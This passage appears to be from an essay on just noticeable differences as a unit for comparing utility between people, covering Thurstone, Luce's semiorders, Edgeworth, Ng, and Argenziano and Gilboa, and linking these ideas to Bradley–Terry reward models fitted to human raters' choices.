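Thurstone's law originally described a single observer who judges each pair many times. Since few people will compare the same handwriting samples hundreds of times, he extended it to a group in which each person judges each pair once. He warned that this requires a new assumption, that opinions across the group follow a normal curve. This is a question of fact, whereas for one person the curve is normal by definition. He considered the assumption safe if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens.

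The data for reward models usually resemble the group case, and there the "noise" includes disagreement between people. Suppose that raters' utility gaps between $x$ and $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $h$. Each rater's choices also have normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the difference between two errors has variance $2\sigma^2$. The share of pooled choices for $x$ is

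$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+h^2}}\right).$$

Let $m = 1$ and $2\sigma^2 = 1$. If the raters all agree ($h = 0$), 84% of the choices favour $x$. If they disagree with $h^2 = 3$, the share falls to 69%, and a developer using the probit formula would fit a gap half as large. The average utility gap and every rater's noise scale are the same in both cases, but in the second, 28% of the raters prefer $y$.

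In the extreme case, $\sigma = 0$, as when Sun and colleagues attribute all the randomness to which annotator gets the comparison. Every rater's JND is then zero, and the unit of the fitted reward comes entirely from the spread of opinion among raters. The reward difference that produces a 75% majority in pooled data therefore need not be any rater's JND.

Thurstone often applied his method to groups. His dispersions for the handwriting samples describe disagreement among several hundred judges. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied Case V to a group of people who each judged a pair only once. Handwriting judges may well differ by small random amounts, but a group judging nationalities could plausibly split into camps, which is the situation he had warned about. Raters of AI responses can split in the same way over political answers, or over whether a chatbot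 should be blunt.

### Luce's semiorders

Economists reached JNDs by asking what it means to be indifferent. Standard theory assumes that indifference is transitive, so someone indifferent between $x$ and $y$, and between $y$ and $z$, must be indifferent between $x$ and $z$. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities.

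His best-known example, as Suzuki (2010) recounts it in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, involves someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The person is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, because nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

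Luce's semiorder allows for this. A person prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when

$$u(x)-u(y)>d,$$

where $d$ is a positive threshold. If neither option beats the other by more than $d$, the person counts as indifferent. Not every pattern of choices fits this description. For example, if someone prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, and is indifferent between $z$ and $w$, they must prefer $x$ to $w$. The reason is that $x$ is more than two thresholds above $z$, and $w$ is at most one threshold away from $z$. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, a short list of such conditions guarantees that some utility function and a fixed threshold represent the preferences.

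The threshold makes a utility scale much less arbitrary than an ordinal one, because any transformation must preserve the number of thresholds between options as well as their order. Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference when one cup has more than 1.5 times as much sugar as another. Starting from one cube, the thresholds fall at 1.5, 2.25, about 3.4 and about 5.1 cubes. The range from one cube to five is therefore just under four thresholds long, and going from 1 to 1.5 cubes changes utility as much as going from about 3.4 to 5.1.

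The utility is only "almost unique", as Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, put it, because choices don't show how it rises within a single threshold. If the options vary continuously and utility has no upper or lower limit, we may replace $u$ by $f(u)$ for any increasing $f$ that satisfies

$$f(a+d)=f(a)+d \quad\text{for every } a.$$

The function can bend in any way between 0 and $d$, but must repeat that shape in every later interval. Many utility differences can still be compared. For example, if $x$ is between four and five thresholds above $y$, and $y$ is between one and two above $z$, then the step from $y$ to $x$ is larger than the step from $z$ to $y$ under every permitted utility function.

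Choices do not determine the size of the threshold, because $u$ and $d$ can be rescaled together, just as $u$ and $s$ can. Argenziano and Gilboa set each person's threshold to 1 and propose comparing people in those units. Choices can show that a change is worth two of Ana's thresholds and one of Ben's, but whether their thresholds should count equally is a moral question.

*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) also complicates the coffee example by noting that someone who wants as little sugar as possible isn't truly indifferent between neighbouring cups and could use a kitchen scale to act on that preference. The scale would shrink the threshold without changing how much the person dislikes sugar.

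### From JNDs to noise scales

Luce described his threshold as a "non-statistical" analogue of the JND. In his model a preference appears suddenly once the gap exceeds $d$, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model the choice probability rises smoothly. To connect the two, fix a probability $p$ between 50% and 100% and say that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ if they choose $x$ more than a fraction $p$ of the time. With utility gap $g$ and noise scale $s$, this happens when

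$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/s}}>p, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad g>s\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The rater's preferences therefore form a semiorder with threshold

$$d_p=s\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 75\%$ the threshold is $s\ln 3$, so one JND is 1.10 noise units, or 1.10 logits. A developer who has fitted a reward model to one rater's choices can convert any reward gap into that rater's JNDs by dividing it by 1.10. A gap of 3, for example, is about 2.7 JNDs.

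The ratio of two raters' thresholds also equals the ratio of their noise scales, because the factor $\ln(p/(1-p))$ cancels. If Ana's noise scale is 1 and Ben's is 2, their 75% thresholds are 1.10 and 2.20, and their 95% thresholds are 2.94 and 5.89, so Ben's is twice Ana's at both levels. The choice of 75% is arbitrary, as Cattell complained, but it doesn't change the ratio between raters' thresholds as long as they all follow the Bradley–Terry model.

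This result depends on everyone's noise having the same shape. The table expresses each threshold as a multiple of the same rater's 75% JND.

| Probability $p$ | Logit model | Probit model | Ratio of logit to probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 2.68 | 2.44 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 | 1.21 |

Suppose Ana's choices follow the logit model, Ben's follow the probit model, and both have the same 75% JND. If we use the 95% threshold as the unit instead, Ana's unit is 10% larger than Ben's, and with the 99% threshold it is 21% larger. The exchange rate between their utilities therefore depends on the conventional choice of threshold, even though neither person's choices have changed.

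For lifted weights, the normal curve seems to have fitted well. Cattell and Fullerton got nearly the same value for the difference judged correctly 75% of the time whether they calculated it from large weight differences, which observers usually judged correctly, or from small ones, which they misjudged more often. They estimated that people would judge a difference of about 21 grams, or 3.4 times their average JND, correctly 99 times in 100. The logit model would have given 26 grams. The same curve may not describe people comparing pieces of writing.

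Carelessness can distort the comparison much more. Suppose Ben has the same utilities and noise scale as Ana, but clicks at random on 5% of comparisons. His 75% threshold is 7% larger than hers, and his 95% threshold is 23% larger. He has no 99% threshold, because he picks the better response at most 97.5% of the time, however large the utility gap.

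## The argument that every just noticeable difference counts equally

JND utilitarianism holds that a just noticeable difference (JND) counts equally whoever experiences it, so society should maximise the sum of people's utilities, each measured in that person's own JNDs. The economist Francis Edgeworth adopted this as an axiom around 1880. Yew-Kwang Ng in 1975, and Argenziano and Gilboa in the 2010s, derived it from premises that look much weaker.

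### Edgeworth's axiom

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth asked how to divide wealth and work to produce the greatest possible happiness. He defined total happiness as a sum over people, moments and degrees of pleasure, with the just perceivable increment as the unit of degree. To add increments across people, he had to treat one person's as interchangeable with another's, so he proposed a first principle: "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Suppose a concert lifts one listener 30 increments above zero, and a walk of the same length lifts each of three people 10 increments above zero. Under Edgeworth's rule, the concert and the three walks are equally worth having.

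He rested the principle partly on the psychology of his day. He credited the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt with showing that Fechner's methods could measure pleasures of the senses. He took from the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain the rule that we should read the same outward signs as evidence of the same inner state. Fechner's methods count increments within one person, and Bain's rule helps us guess how many increments someone else feels, but neither shows that every increment counts equally, so that remains an extra assumption.

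Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), called the principle "incapable of proof", but he did argue for it in the case of a single person. If someone preferred one just perceivable increment to another, the preferred one would have to contain more pleasure. It would then consist of at least two increments, so it wouldn't be *just* perceivable. This argument works only if the person's threshold is the same size everywhere on the scale. Where judgment gets noisier, as with Thurstone's hard-to-judge handwriting, a larger increment can still be only just noticeable. Edgeworth admitted that his reasoning had "no pretence to deduction". He compared the principle to the rule in probability theory that cases we can't tell apart count as equally likely, which people accept but can't prove.

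To extend the principle across people, he argued that estimating other people's pleasures is no harder in kind than estimating one's own. We are less sure about others, but we can observe many of them and average. Averaging makes the count of increments more accurate, but it doesn't show whether Ana's increment is worth as much as Ben's.

### The unequal shares Edgeworth drew from it

Counting increments equally can lead to unequal shares of wealth. Edgeworth said that one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if they get more pleasure both from any given amount of means (chiefly wealth) and from any given addition to it. He assumed that each further addition brings less pleasure than the one before. He imagined handing out wealth a little at a time, always to the person who would gain most from the next bit. People with equal capacities end up with equal shares, and people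 with greater capacities get more.

How much more depends on how pleasure grows with wealth. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs the formula from Edgeworth's first book, published in 1877. Person $i$'s pleasure from wealth $y_i$ is

$$k_i\left(f(y_i)-f(\beta_i)\right),$$

where $k_i$ is the person's capacity, $\beta_i$ is the level at which pleasure begins, and $f$ rises ever more slowly. If $f$ is the logarithm, as in Fechner's law, then the last pound adds $k_i/y_i$ to person $i$'s pleasure. The total is greatest when this ratio is the same for everyone, so each person's share is proportional to $k_i$.

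We would calculate each person's capacity, $k$, from the smallest percentage change in wealth they notice. Someone who can notice a 5% change has $k = 1/\ln 1.05$, or about 20.5, and someone who notices nothing smaller than 10% has $k = 1/\ln 1.10$, or about 10.5. If they have £300 to divide, the more sensitive person should get about £198 and the other about £102.

Edgeworth never measured anyone's capacity this way. He relied on what he thought was known about heredity and evolution, and concluded that a utilitarian could find some justification for the privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex". He suggested extra votes for people with a greater capacity for happiness. He also derived a rule that only people above a certain capacity should have children, though he said it would need modifying in practice. By similar reasoning, he assigned more work to people who tire less easily,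 so much more that they would end up more tired than everyone else. His main exception was famine, when he thought people with unequal capacities should get equal shares because no refined pleasure could make up for another person's starvation.

Baccini argues, against an earlier reading by Peter Newman, that the hierarchy was part of Edgeworth's system from the start rather than an addition to a neutral framework. In his 1877 book, Edgeworth already denied that a famous gorilla, Mr Pongo, should "count for one", and he used the same scale of evolution to compare groups of people. Baccini seems right about the history, but the principle that increments count equally does not logically imply a ranking of people. The ranking also requires a factual claim that some people get more increments from the same wealth, and Edgeworth had no counts to support his. Still, the principle makes everyone's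 share depend on such claims, which is a good reason to insist on measuring.

### Ng's majority criterion

Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson*, set out to derive Edgeworth's principle from premises that are easier to accept. The central premise, the Weak Majority Preference criterion, is that $x$ is better for society than $y$ if nobody prefers $y$ to $x$ and at least half of the people prefer $x$ to $y$. (For an odd number of people, one short of a majority is enough, as long as at least one other person's utility is no lower in $x$.) The second premise, finite sensibility, is that people don't notice small enough differences in their own utility.

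If people noticed every difference, the criterion would be very hard to reject, since half of the people would gain and nobody would lose. With finite sensibility, it is a stronger assumption, because it counts $x$ as better even though some of the people with no preference may be slightly worse off in $x$ without noticing. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, calls it weaker than the strong Pareto principle, which approves any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. This is true only if an unnoticeable loss doesn't count as a harm.

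To simplify the proof, we can measure each person's utility in units of their own threshold, so that someone prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when $x$ gives them over 1 unit more utility than $y$. Suppose half of the people gain 1.01 and the other half lose 1. Only the gainers notice, so social welfare rises. The same is true for any gain above 1, however close to 1 it is. If welfare never jumps when utilities change by a tiny amount, then it can't fall when the gain is exactly 1. Now suppose half lose 1.01 and the other half gain 1. Only the losers notice, so welfare falls, and by the same reasoning it can't rise when the loss is exactly 1. Welfare must therefore stay the same when half gain exactly 1 and half lose exactly 1.

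The criterion applies to any half of the population, so we can make two such changes, each with a different half. Suppose four people all start at 10.

| Step | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana and Ben gain 1, Cara and Dan lose 1 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Ana and Cara gain 1, Ben and Dan lose 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Welfare stays the same at each step, so the last row is exactly as good as the first. Ben and Cara are back where they started, but Ana has gained two units and Dan has lost two. The same two steps work from any starting point, for any two people, and in a population of any even size. So two of Ana's thresholds count exactly as much as two of Dan's, however well off either of them is.

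In Luce's coffee example, small differences added up along a chain of indifferences. Ng's chain avoids this because its steps leave social welfare *exactly* equal, and exact equality carries over from one step to the next. This assumes that welfare doesn't jump. Ng and the philosopher Peter Singer (1983) defend that assumption as reasonable in a reply to a critic.

These exchanges don't quite prove that welfare is the sum of utilities, because they only involve steps of whole thresholds. Suppose that society adds up $h(u_i)$ instead of $u_i$, with

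$$h(u)=u+0.1\sin(2\pi u).$$

This function always rises with $u$, and it rises by exactly 1 whenever $u$ rises by 1. A noticeable gain therefore adds more than 1 to welfare, and an unnoticeable loss takes away at most 1, so the rule satisfies Ng's criterion without being a plain sum of the $u_i$. Argenziano and Gilboa explain that Ng excluded such ripples by assuming that the welfare function is smooth and bends in only one direction. The ripples matter little in practice, since they never add up to more than a fraction of a threshold per person.

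The figure of one half matters much more. If a quarter of the people were enough, Ana could gain 1.1 while Ben, Cara and Dan each lost 1, and this would count as an improvement. If each of the four took a turn as the gainer, everyone would end up 1.9 units worse off after four supposed improvements. Requiring three quarters avoids this contradiction, but the criterion then no longer makes everyone's utility count equally. Dan's utility could count double, because noticeable gains to the other three would still outweigh an unnoticeable loss to him. *The utilitarian criterion, finite sensibility, and the weak majority preference principle*, a later analysis of Ng's approach, similarly concludes that the utilitarian sum is the unique result only for very special choices of the premise.

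Ng's criterion therefore already assumes that everyone's thresholds count equally. Suppose that, in a society of only Ana and Ben, Ana gains 1.1 thresholds and Ben loses 0.9. Someone who thinks Ben's thresholds should count double would see a net loss of 0.7, but the criterion counts the change as an improvement. Anyone with a reason to weight people's thresholds unequally therefore has the same reason to reject the criterion. The proof is still useful because it turns a claim about units into a claim about votes, which people may find easier to judge. It also fixes the weights, unlike the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 derivation of utilitarianism from choices under risk. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, points out that Harsanyi's axioms give only a weighted sum. Getting equal weights also requires the assumption that everyone counts alike and a common unit, for which thresholds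 are one candidate.

### Argenziano and Gilboa's consistency axiom

Argenziano and Gilboa avoid counting people. In their model, society chooses how to distribute goods, and person $i$ prefers one bundle for themselves to another exactly when its utility is higher by more than a threshold $d_i$. Society's preferences have the same form, with a welfare function $W$ and a threshold $d_0$, which we can set to 1.

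Under their Consistency axiom, when only one person's bundle changes, society prefers the change if and only if that person does.

The "if" half is close to the Pareto principle, since nobody else has a stake in the change. The "only if" half is more unusual, because it makes society no more sensitive than the person concerned. If Ben can't tell two bundles apart, society must also treat the difference between them as too small to matter.

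A two-person example shows why welfare becomes a sum. Suppose Ana has utility $a$ and a threshold of 1, and Ben has utility $b$ and a threshold of 2.

1. Raise Ana's utility by exactly 1 and leave Ben's bundle alone. Ana is indifferent, so society is too, and $W$ rises by at most 1.
2. Raise it by slightly more than 1 instead. Ana now prefers the change, so society does, and $W$ rises by more than 1.
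3. $W$ is continuous, so a rise of exactly 1 in Ana's utility must raise $W$ by exactly 1.
4. The same reasoning shows that a rise of exactly 2 in Ben's utility also raises $W$ by exactly 1.

None of these steps depends on the starting values of $a$ and $b$. For any whole numbers $m$ and $k$, repeating them gives

$$W(a+m,\; b+2k)=W(a,b)+m+k.$$

Ana's utility therefore contributes $a/1$ and Ben's contributes $b/2$. The general theorem covers what Argenziano and Gilboa call a JND grid, a set of allocations in which any two differ by a whole number of thresholds for every person. On such a grid,

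$$W(x)=c+\sum_i \frac{u_i(x_i)}{d_i},$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s bundle and $c$ is a constant. (Their abstract describes the weights as proportional to people's JNDs, but the theorem makes them inversely proportional, so a person with a smaller threshold gets a larger weight.) The proof also assumes that utilities are continuous and have no upper or lower limit.

The sum follows from the assumption that society has a single fixed threshold. Suppose society wanted to favour the worse off and used $W=\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$. Raising Ana's utility from 1 to 2 would add 0.41 to $W$, but raising it from 100 to 101 would add only 0.05. Each change is just too small for Ana to notice, so no single social threshold can match hers at both levels. Consistency therefore rules out extra concern for people with low utility, which many critics of utilitarianism would consider a lot to give up for an axiom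 about sensitivity.

As in Ng's proof, one premise, here Consistency, already contains the equality between people. Suppose a planner cares about the raw sum $a+b$. Ben wouldn't notice a 1.5 increase in his utility, but it raises the planner's welfare function by 1.5, which is above society's threshold. The planner prefers the change and Ben doesn't, so the planner violates Consistency. Without the "only if" half, society could give any person a larger weight than $1/d_i$ and could also use rules that aren't sums. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that the axiom implicitly compares people's JNDs, and sum it up as "one person, one jnd". If society has ordinary preferences with no threshold, they must separately assume that society doesn't mind who receives an improvement of one JND, which makes the moral premise much easier to see.

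### Weighted, unweighted and the need for private goods

Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism, while Ng calls his unweighted. Ng showed in 2024 that the two differ only in notation. Argenziano and Gilboa let each person's utility come in any unit and then divide it by that person's threshold. Ng first rescales everyone's utility so that each threshold is 1, then adds the utilities without weights. In the example above, Argenziano and Gilboa would give Ben's utility a weight of one half, and Ng would halve Ben's utility and give it a weight of 1, so both rules add $b/2$.

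Argenziano and Gilboa find their premise, Consistency, easier to accept than Ng's criterion, partly because Consistency never allows one person to gain from another's unnoticed loss. Ng replies that both theorems lead to the same sum, and that such trades count as improvements under that sum whichever axiom it is derived from.

Ng also identifies two assumptions that make Consistency plausible. The first is that all goods are private, so a change alters only people's own bundles, not public goods or things like the weather. The second is that people care only about their own bundles. If Ben smokes near Ana, envies her car or worries about her health, then holding Ana's bundle fixed doesn't hold her utility fixed, and society has no reason to follow Ben's preference alone.

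Ng repairs the argument by holding other people's *utility levels* fixed instead of their bundles. The proof still works, because it never uses the bundles for anything else. But the repair weakens Argenziano and Gilboa's claim that data on consumers' choices are enough, because a market researcher can see whether Ana's shopping basket has changed more easily than whether her utility has.

Reward models need the repaired version. Raters compare the same two responses, so nobody can change Ana's response while leaving Ben's alone, as they could with private goods. Ng's version requires a pair of responses that Ben values exactly equally and Ana doesn't. Seeing no preference in Ben's choices doesn't establish that he values the responses equally, because he might have a preference below his threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa describe a stricter test in an earlier draft, in which two options have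 equal utility if they compare in the same way with every third option. A developer could in principle apply this test to a rater, but it would take many comparisons.

### Disabled parking and progressive taxation

Argenziano and Gilboa also defend the rule by its results. In their main example, Jim and Bob drive to work in the same department, which has one reserved parking space. Jim uses a wheelchair and Bob can walk. Most people would give the space to Jim because getting around is harder for him, and the JND rule gives the same result. Having to climb two steps might be below Bob's threshold and well above Jim's. They make the same argument about a young athlete walking beside an old man with a heavy bag. Carrying the bag is "no big deal" for the athlete, which they interpret as very few JNDs.

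Their second main case is progressive taxation. Ten cents' worth of bread makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving, but someone who consumes \$500 worth of goods a day probably won't notice another dollar's worth. If Weber's law applies to daily spending and people notice changes of 5%, then moving \$20 a day from someone who spends \$500 to someone who spends \$20 takes 0.8 JNDs from the first person and gives the second about 14. Argenziano and Gilboa consider it an advantage that the case for progressive taxation then follows from their axiom and facts about perception, without a separate judgment about rich and poor.

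These cases support comparing people's gains and losses, but they give little reason to use the JND as the unit. In the tax example, both people respond to money in the same way, so any measure that rises more slowly at higher incomes would favour the transfer. Jim and Bob differ, but Jim would also get the space under a measure of pain, effort or lost time. The intuition seems to depend on the size of his burden. If the two men found the walk equally hard, and Jim were merely more consistent in his choices about it, few people would think he deserved the space for that reason.

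A better test would hold the burden fixed and vary only the threshold. We should be cautious about the rule that gives Jim the parking space, because Edgeworth used the same rule to conclude that the upper classes should get a larger share of wealth.

### Adding up one reward model per rater

The link between JNDs and noise scales makes it possible to translate Argenziano and Gilboa's rule into Bradley–Terry rewards. Suppose a developer has enough comparisons to fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater, and then adds up the scores:

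$$R(x)=\sum_i r_i(x).$$

Each rater's reward gap is their utility gap divided by their noise scale, and their 75% JND is $d_i=s_i\ln 3$. Therefore

$$R(x)-R(y)=\sum_i\frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{s_i}=\ln 3\,\sum_i\frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{d_i}.$$

The factor $\ln 3$ is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Adding separately fitted Bradley–Terry rewards is therefore JND utilitarianism, with each rater's utility weighted by $1/s_i$.

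Since each reward gap is the logarithm of a rater's odds, adding the gaps multiplies the odds. Suppose Ana picks $x$ over $y$ 88.1% of the time, odds of 7.4 to 1, and Ben picks $y$ 73.1% of the time, odds of 2.7 to 1 the other way. The combined odds are 7.4/2.7, or 2.7 to 1 in favour of $x$, and the reward gap is $2-1=1$. Now suppose we somehow knew their utilities on a common scale, and Ana's gap was 2 with a noise scale of 1 while Ben's was 3 with a noise scale of 3. The choice frequencies would be the same, but the sum of utilities would favour $y$.

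The summed reward satisfies Ng's criterion. If at least half of the raters pick $x$ over $y$ more than 75% of the time, each of them adds more than $\ln 3$ to the reward gap. If none of the other raters picks $y$ more than 75% of the time, they each subtract at most $\ln 3$, so the total is positive. The same argument works with 60% or 95% in place of 75%.

Consistency also has a natural counterpart, which here gives an exact sum rather than one confined to a grid. If $x$ and $y$ differ in utility only for Ana, we can require the social reward $R$ to reproduce her choice probability when put into the Bradley–Terry formula. Then $R(x)-R(y)$ must equal her utility gap divided by her noise scale, whatever the size of the gap. When two responses differ in utility for everyone, we can move from one to the other by changing one rater's utility at a time and add up the contributions. This assumes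 that the intermediate responses exist, for example one that Ana likes as much as $x$ and Ben likes as much as $y$.

Argenziano and Gilboa suggest a similar way to remove the grid, by applying Consistency at every probability threshold between 50% and 100% and adding axioms that connect the thresholds. This causes no conflict if all the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. If some follow the probit model instead, the required weights differ between thresholds, so no single weighted sum can satisfy Consistency at every threshold.

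Edgeworth's principle applies to reward models less directly than the two later arguments do. His unit is an increment of felt pleasure, whereas a noise scale measures how consistent choices are. Ng's theorem is about preferences, but he thinks society should ultimately count happiness when the two differ. Preferences and happiness can differ greatly for paid raters. A rater who carefully applies a developer's guidelines may choose between two responses with almost no noise and get no pleasure from either.

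## Objections to counting just noticeable differences

In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz turned Edgeworth's idea into a procedure for group decisions. Each person sorts the options into "levels of discretion", where they can tell apart options on neighbouring levels but not options on the same level. The procedure adds up each option's level numbers across people and picks the option with the highest total. It assumes that moving one person up one level matters as much as moving anyone else up one level.

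*Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity* (Alexandrie, 2023) lists Goodman and Markowitz among the supporters of the just noticeable difference as a unit for comparing utility between people, and Arrow, Sen, and Luce and Raiffa among its critics. Luce was a critic even though later economists based their case for the unit on his semiorders.

The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström defended the unit. Bergström (1982), in *Om välfärdspolitikens målsättning* ("On the aim of welfare policy"), names Arrow, Sen and John Rawls as critics and finds two main complaints in the literature. The more technical one is that the number of noticeable steps between two options depends on which other options are available. Suppose Ana can't tell tea A from tea B, or B from C, but can tell A from C. If only A and B are available, they share a level. If C is also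 available, she can tell A from B indirectly, because B tastes the same as C and A doesn't.

Bergström proposes counting the largest number of noticeable steps that someone could take between two options, passing through any logically possible option. He admits that nobody yet knows how to estimate this number by experiment. A fitted Bradley–Terry model offers a shortcut. If a rater picks $x$ over $y$ 90% of the time, the model places $x$ 2.20 logits, or two JNDs, above $y$, whether or not any option lies between them. This shortcut requires the noise scale to be the same for every pair.

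### Fine discrimination and strong feeling

The other complaint is that the method favours people who discriminate finely. Ana, for example, might distinguish 40 degrees of pain between none and the worst she has known, while Ben distinguishes only 10. A doctor has one dose of a drug that would either remove Ben's pain entirely, a gain of 10 steps, or reduce Ana's by 12 steps, less than a third of her range. If the doctor decides by counting steps, Ana gets the dose. But if the worst pain is equally bad for both, Ben has much more to gain.

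The example is an objection to Edgeworth's premise that one person's just perceivable increment equals anyone else's. The number of noticeable steps between two states depends on how far apart they feel and on how small a difference the person can notice, but only how far apart they feel seems to matter morally. In the notation for raters, Ana and Ben can have the same utility gap $g$ while Ben has a larger noise scale $s$, so $g/s$ understates what he has at stake.

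Bergström treats the complaint as one about fairness. In his example, a resource would raise his well-being by ten steps or yours by nine, so the method may tell us to give him all of it. He replies that he may discern ten steps because he is worse off and notices improvements more easily, in which case the result isn't so unfair. More importantly, he thinks anyone who still objects is objecting to utilitarianism itself, which always gives resources to whoever gains most from them. He finds the method extremely plausible on utilitarian grounds, because a utilitarian wants to increase well-being and only the well-being people notice matters, so it is natural to call two increases equal if people notice them equally.

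This answers the complaint about fairness but not the doctor's case. A utilitarian who believes that the two patients' worst pains are equally bad will give the drug to Ben because that removes more suffering. The disagreement is about whether steps measure suffering correctly, which the utilitarian principle doesn't settle.

Bergström also argues for the smallest noticeable change by ruling out other ways to compare people's well-being. He sees no reason to think that the largest possible change in well-being is the same for everyone, so he rejects setting the distance between each person's best and worst states equal. John Harsanyi and Richard Brandt suggested looking for psychological laws that link observable facts to the size of people's feelings, but to discover such laws we would already need a way to compare those sizes. Imagining ourselves in someone else's position has the same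 problem, because we can only imagine their feelings correctly if we know how strong they are.

The argument against equal ranges seems to work just as well against equal steps, because postulating that everyone's smallest change is the same size seems as arbitrary as postulating this of everyone's largest. Danielsson (1983), in *Hur man inte kan mäta välmåga* ("How not to measure well-being"), also separates the claim that two people's JNDs have the same moral weight from the claim that they are the same size. Bergström's reasons, he observes, mostly concern moral weight, but the doctor needs to know about size.

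Defenders of the unit can still ask how anyone knows that Ben's pain is as bad as Ana's. The question is fair, but we have evidence besides how finely each of them can tell levels of pain apart, such as what each would give up to end the pain. If the other evidence all suggested that they suffer equally, and only the number of noticeable steps differed, it would be strange to conclude from the steps that one suffers more.

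### The wine connoisseur

Argenziano and Gilboa offer a counterexample to their own rule. A connoisseur and a layperson are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. Many JNDs separate the bottles for the connoisseur but few do for the layperson, so Edgeworth's principle gives the better bottle to the connoisseur. Argenziano and Gilboa concede that most people find this kind of result "counter-intuitive if not blatantly outrageous".

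They explain the reaction by acquired taste. The layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, but only by drinking it, and wealth may have given the connoisseur the chance to do so. The example therefore seems to reward past privilege. They still hold that JNDs count equally, but they reject the assumption that a single evening is the right period to count over.

In their two-period model, a person who drinks quantities $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the good wine gets

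$$A\ln(1+w_1)+\left[A+B\left(1-e^{-w_1}\right)\right]\ln(1+w_2)$$

$A$ is the person's initial sensitivity, and $B$ is their ability to acquire taste. Drinking good wine in the first period raises their sensitivity in the second to at most $A+B$.

Let the connoisseur have $A=2$ and $B=0$, and the layperson $A=1$ and $B=4$. On each of two evenings, one of them gets a whole bottle of good wine. If the connoisseur gets both bottles, the total is 2.77 JNDs. If the layperson gets both, the first adds only 0.69, but it raises their sensitivity from 1 to about 3.5, so the second adds 2.45 and the total is 3.14. The layperson should therefore get both, even though the connoisseur would enjoy the first bottle twice as much. More evenings would strengthen the case for educating the layperson. Argenziano and Gilboa extend the idea to children and the arts, where a lifetime of enjoyment for the few who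 acquire the taste might justify exposing everyone.

The reply depends entirely on $B$. If the layperson has lost most of their sense of smell, $B$ is zero, and the connoisseur gets the good bottle every evening, no matter how many evenings there are. Even where the reply works, the layperson gets wine because it will lead to more JNDs later, which isn't the reason most people would give for sharing it.

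Whether the result for a fixed difference is objectionable depends on why the layperson notices less. Someone who gets hardly any pleasure from the better wine loses little by drinking the ordinary one, and many people would accept that result. But the layperson might enjoy the better wine as much as the connoisseur and just be bad at telling similar wines apart. The rule would still favour the connoisseur, for the same reason it favoured Ana over Ben in the doctor's case, and a model of acquired taste does not resolve this objection.

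### Losses that nobody notices

JNDs also raise the question of what to do about changes too small to notice. Suppose that in a town of 1,000,001 people, everyone else gives Ana one cent. She notices her gain of \$10,000, and nobody else notices their loss. If society should approve whatever benefits someone noticeably and harms nobody noticeably, it should approve this collection, and then the same collection for every other person in the town in turn. By the end, each person has received a million cents and paid a million cents, so a series of changes that each counted as an improvement has left everyone with the money they started with.

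Argenziano and Gilboa use such cycles to explain why their Consistency axiom covers only changes that leave everyone else's bundle exactly as it was. They add that the scheme involves "a feeling of deception", like fine print, because people may notice in the long run what they can't notice now.

They raise the same complaint against Ng's majority criterion. Ng replies that his criterion doesn't support the town's collection, which noticeably benefits one person rather than half the town. In a society of two, it does support a one-cent transfer that only the recipient notices. But he thinks such a transfer does raise welfare, provided it has no administrative costs, bad incentives or other harmful side effects.

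Adding up JNDs handles the town's collection better than either side's axioms suggest, because the sum includes fractions of a JND. If everyone has \$20,000 and notices changes of 5%, and pleasure follows Fechner's logarithm within a threshold as well as between thresholds, then one cent is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a JND to each giver. A million givers lose about 10.2 JNDs between them and Ana gains 8.3, so the collection makes things worse. If Ana started with only \$2,000, she would gain about 37 JNDs and the collection would make things better. There can't be a cycle, because each allocation has a single total and a series of rising totals can't return to its starting point.

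The drawback is that losses nobody notices now count, which is hard to reconcile with Bergström's claim, in his defence, that only noticeable increases matter. Danielsson objects that counting only noticeable increases conflicts with the Pareto principle, which says that $x$ is better than $y$ if $x$ is better for someone and worse for nobody. Many regard this principle as a basic part of utilitarianism. Danielsson's example has three people and three options, and the numbers below, in JNDs, are one possible set of values for it.

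| Option | Ana | Cara | Dan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| $z$ | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

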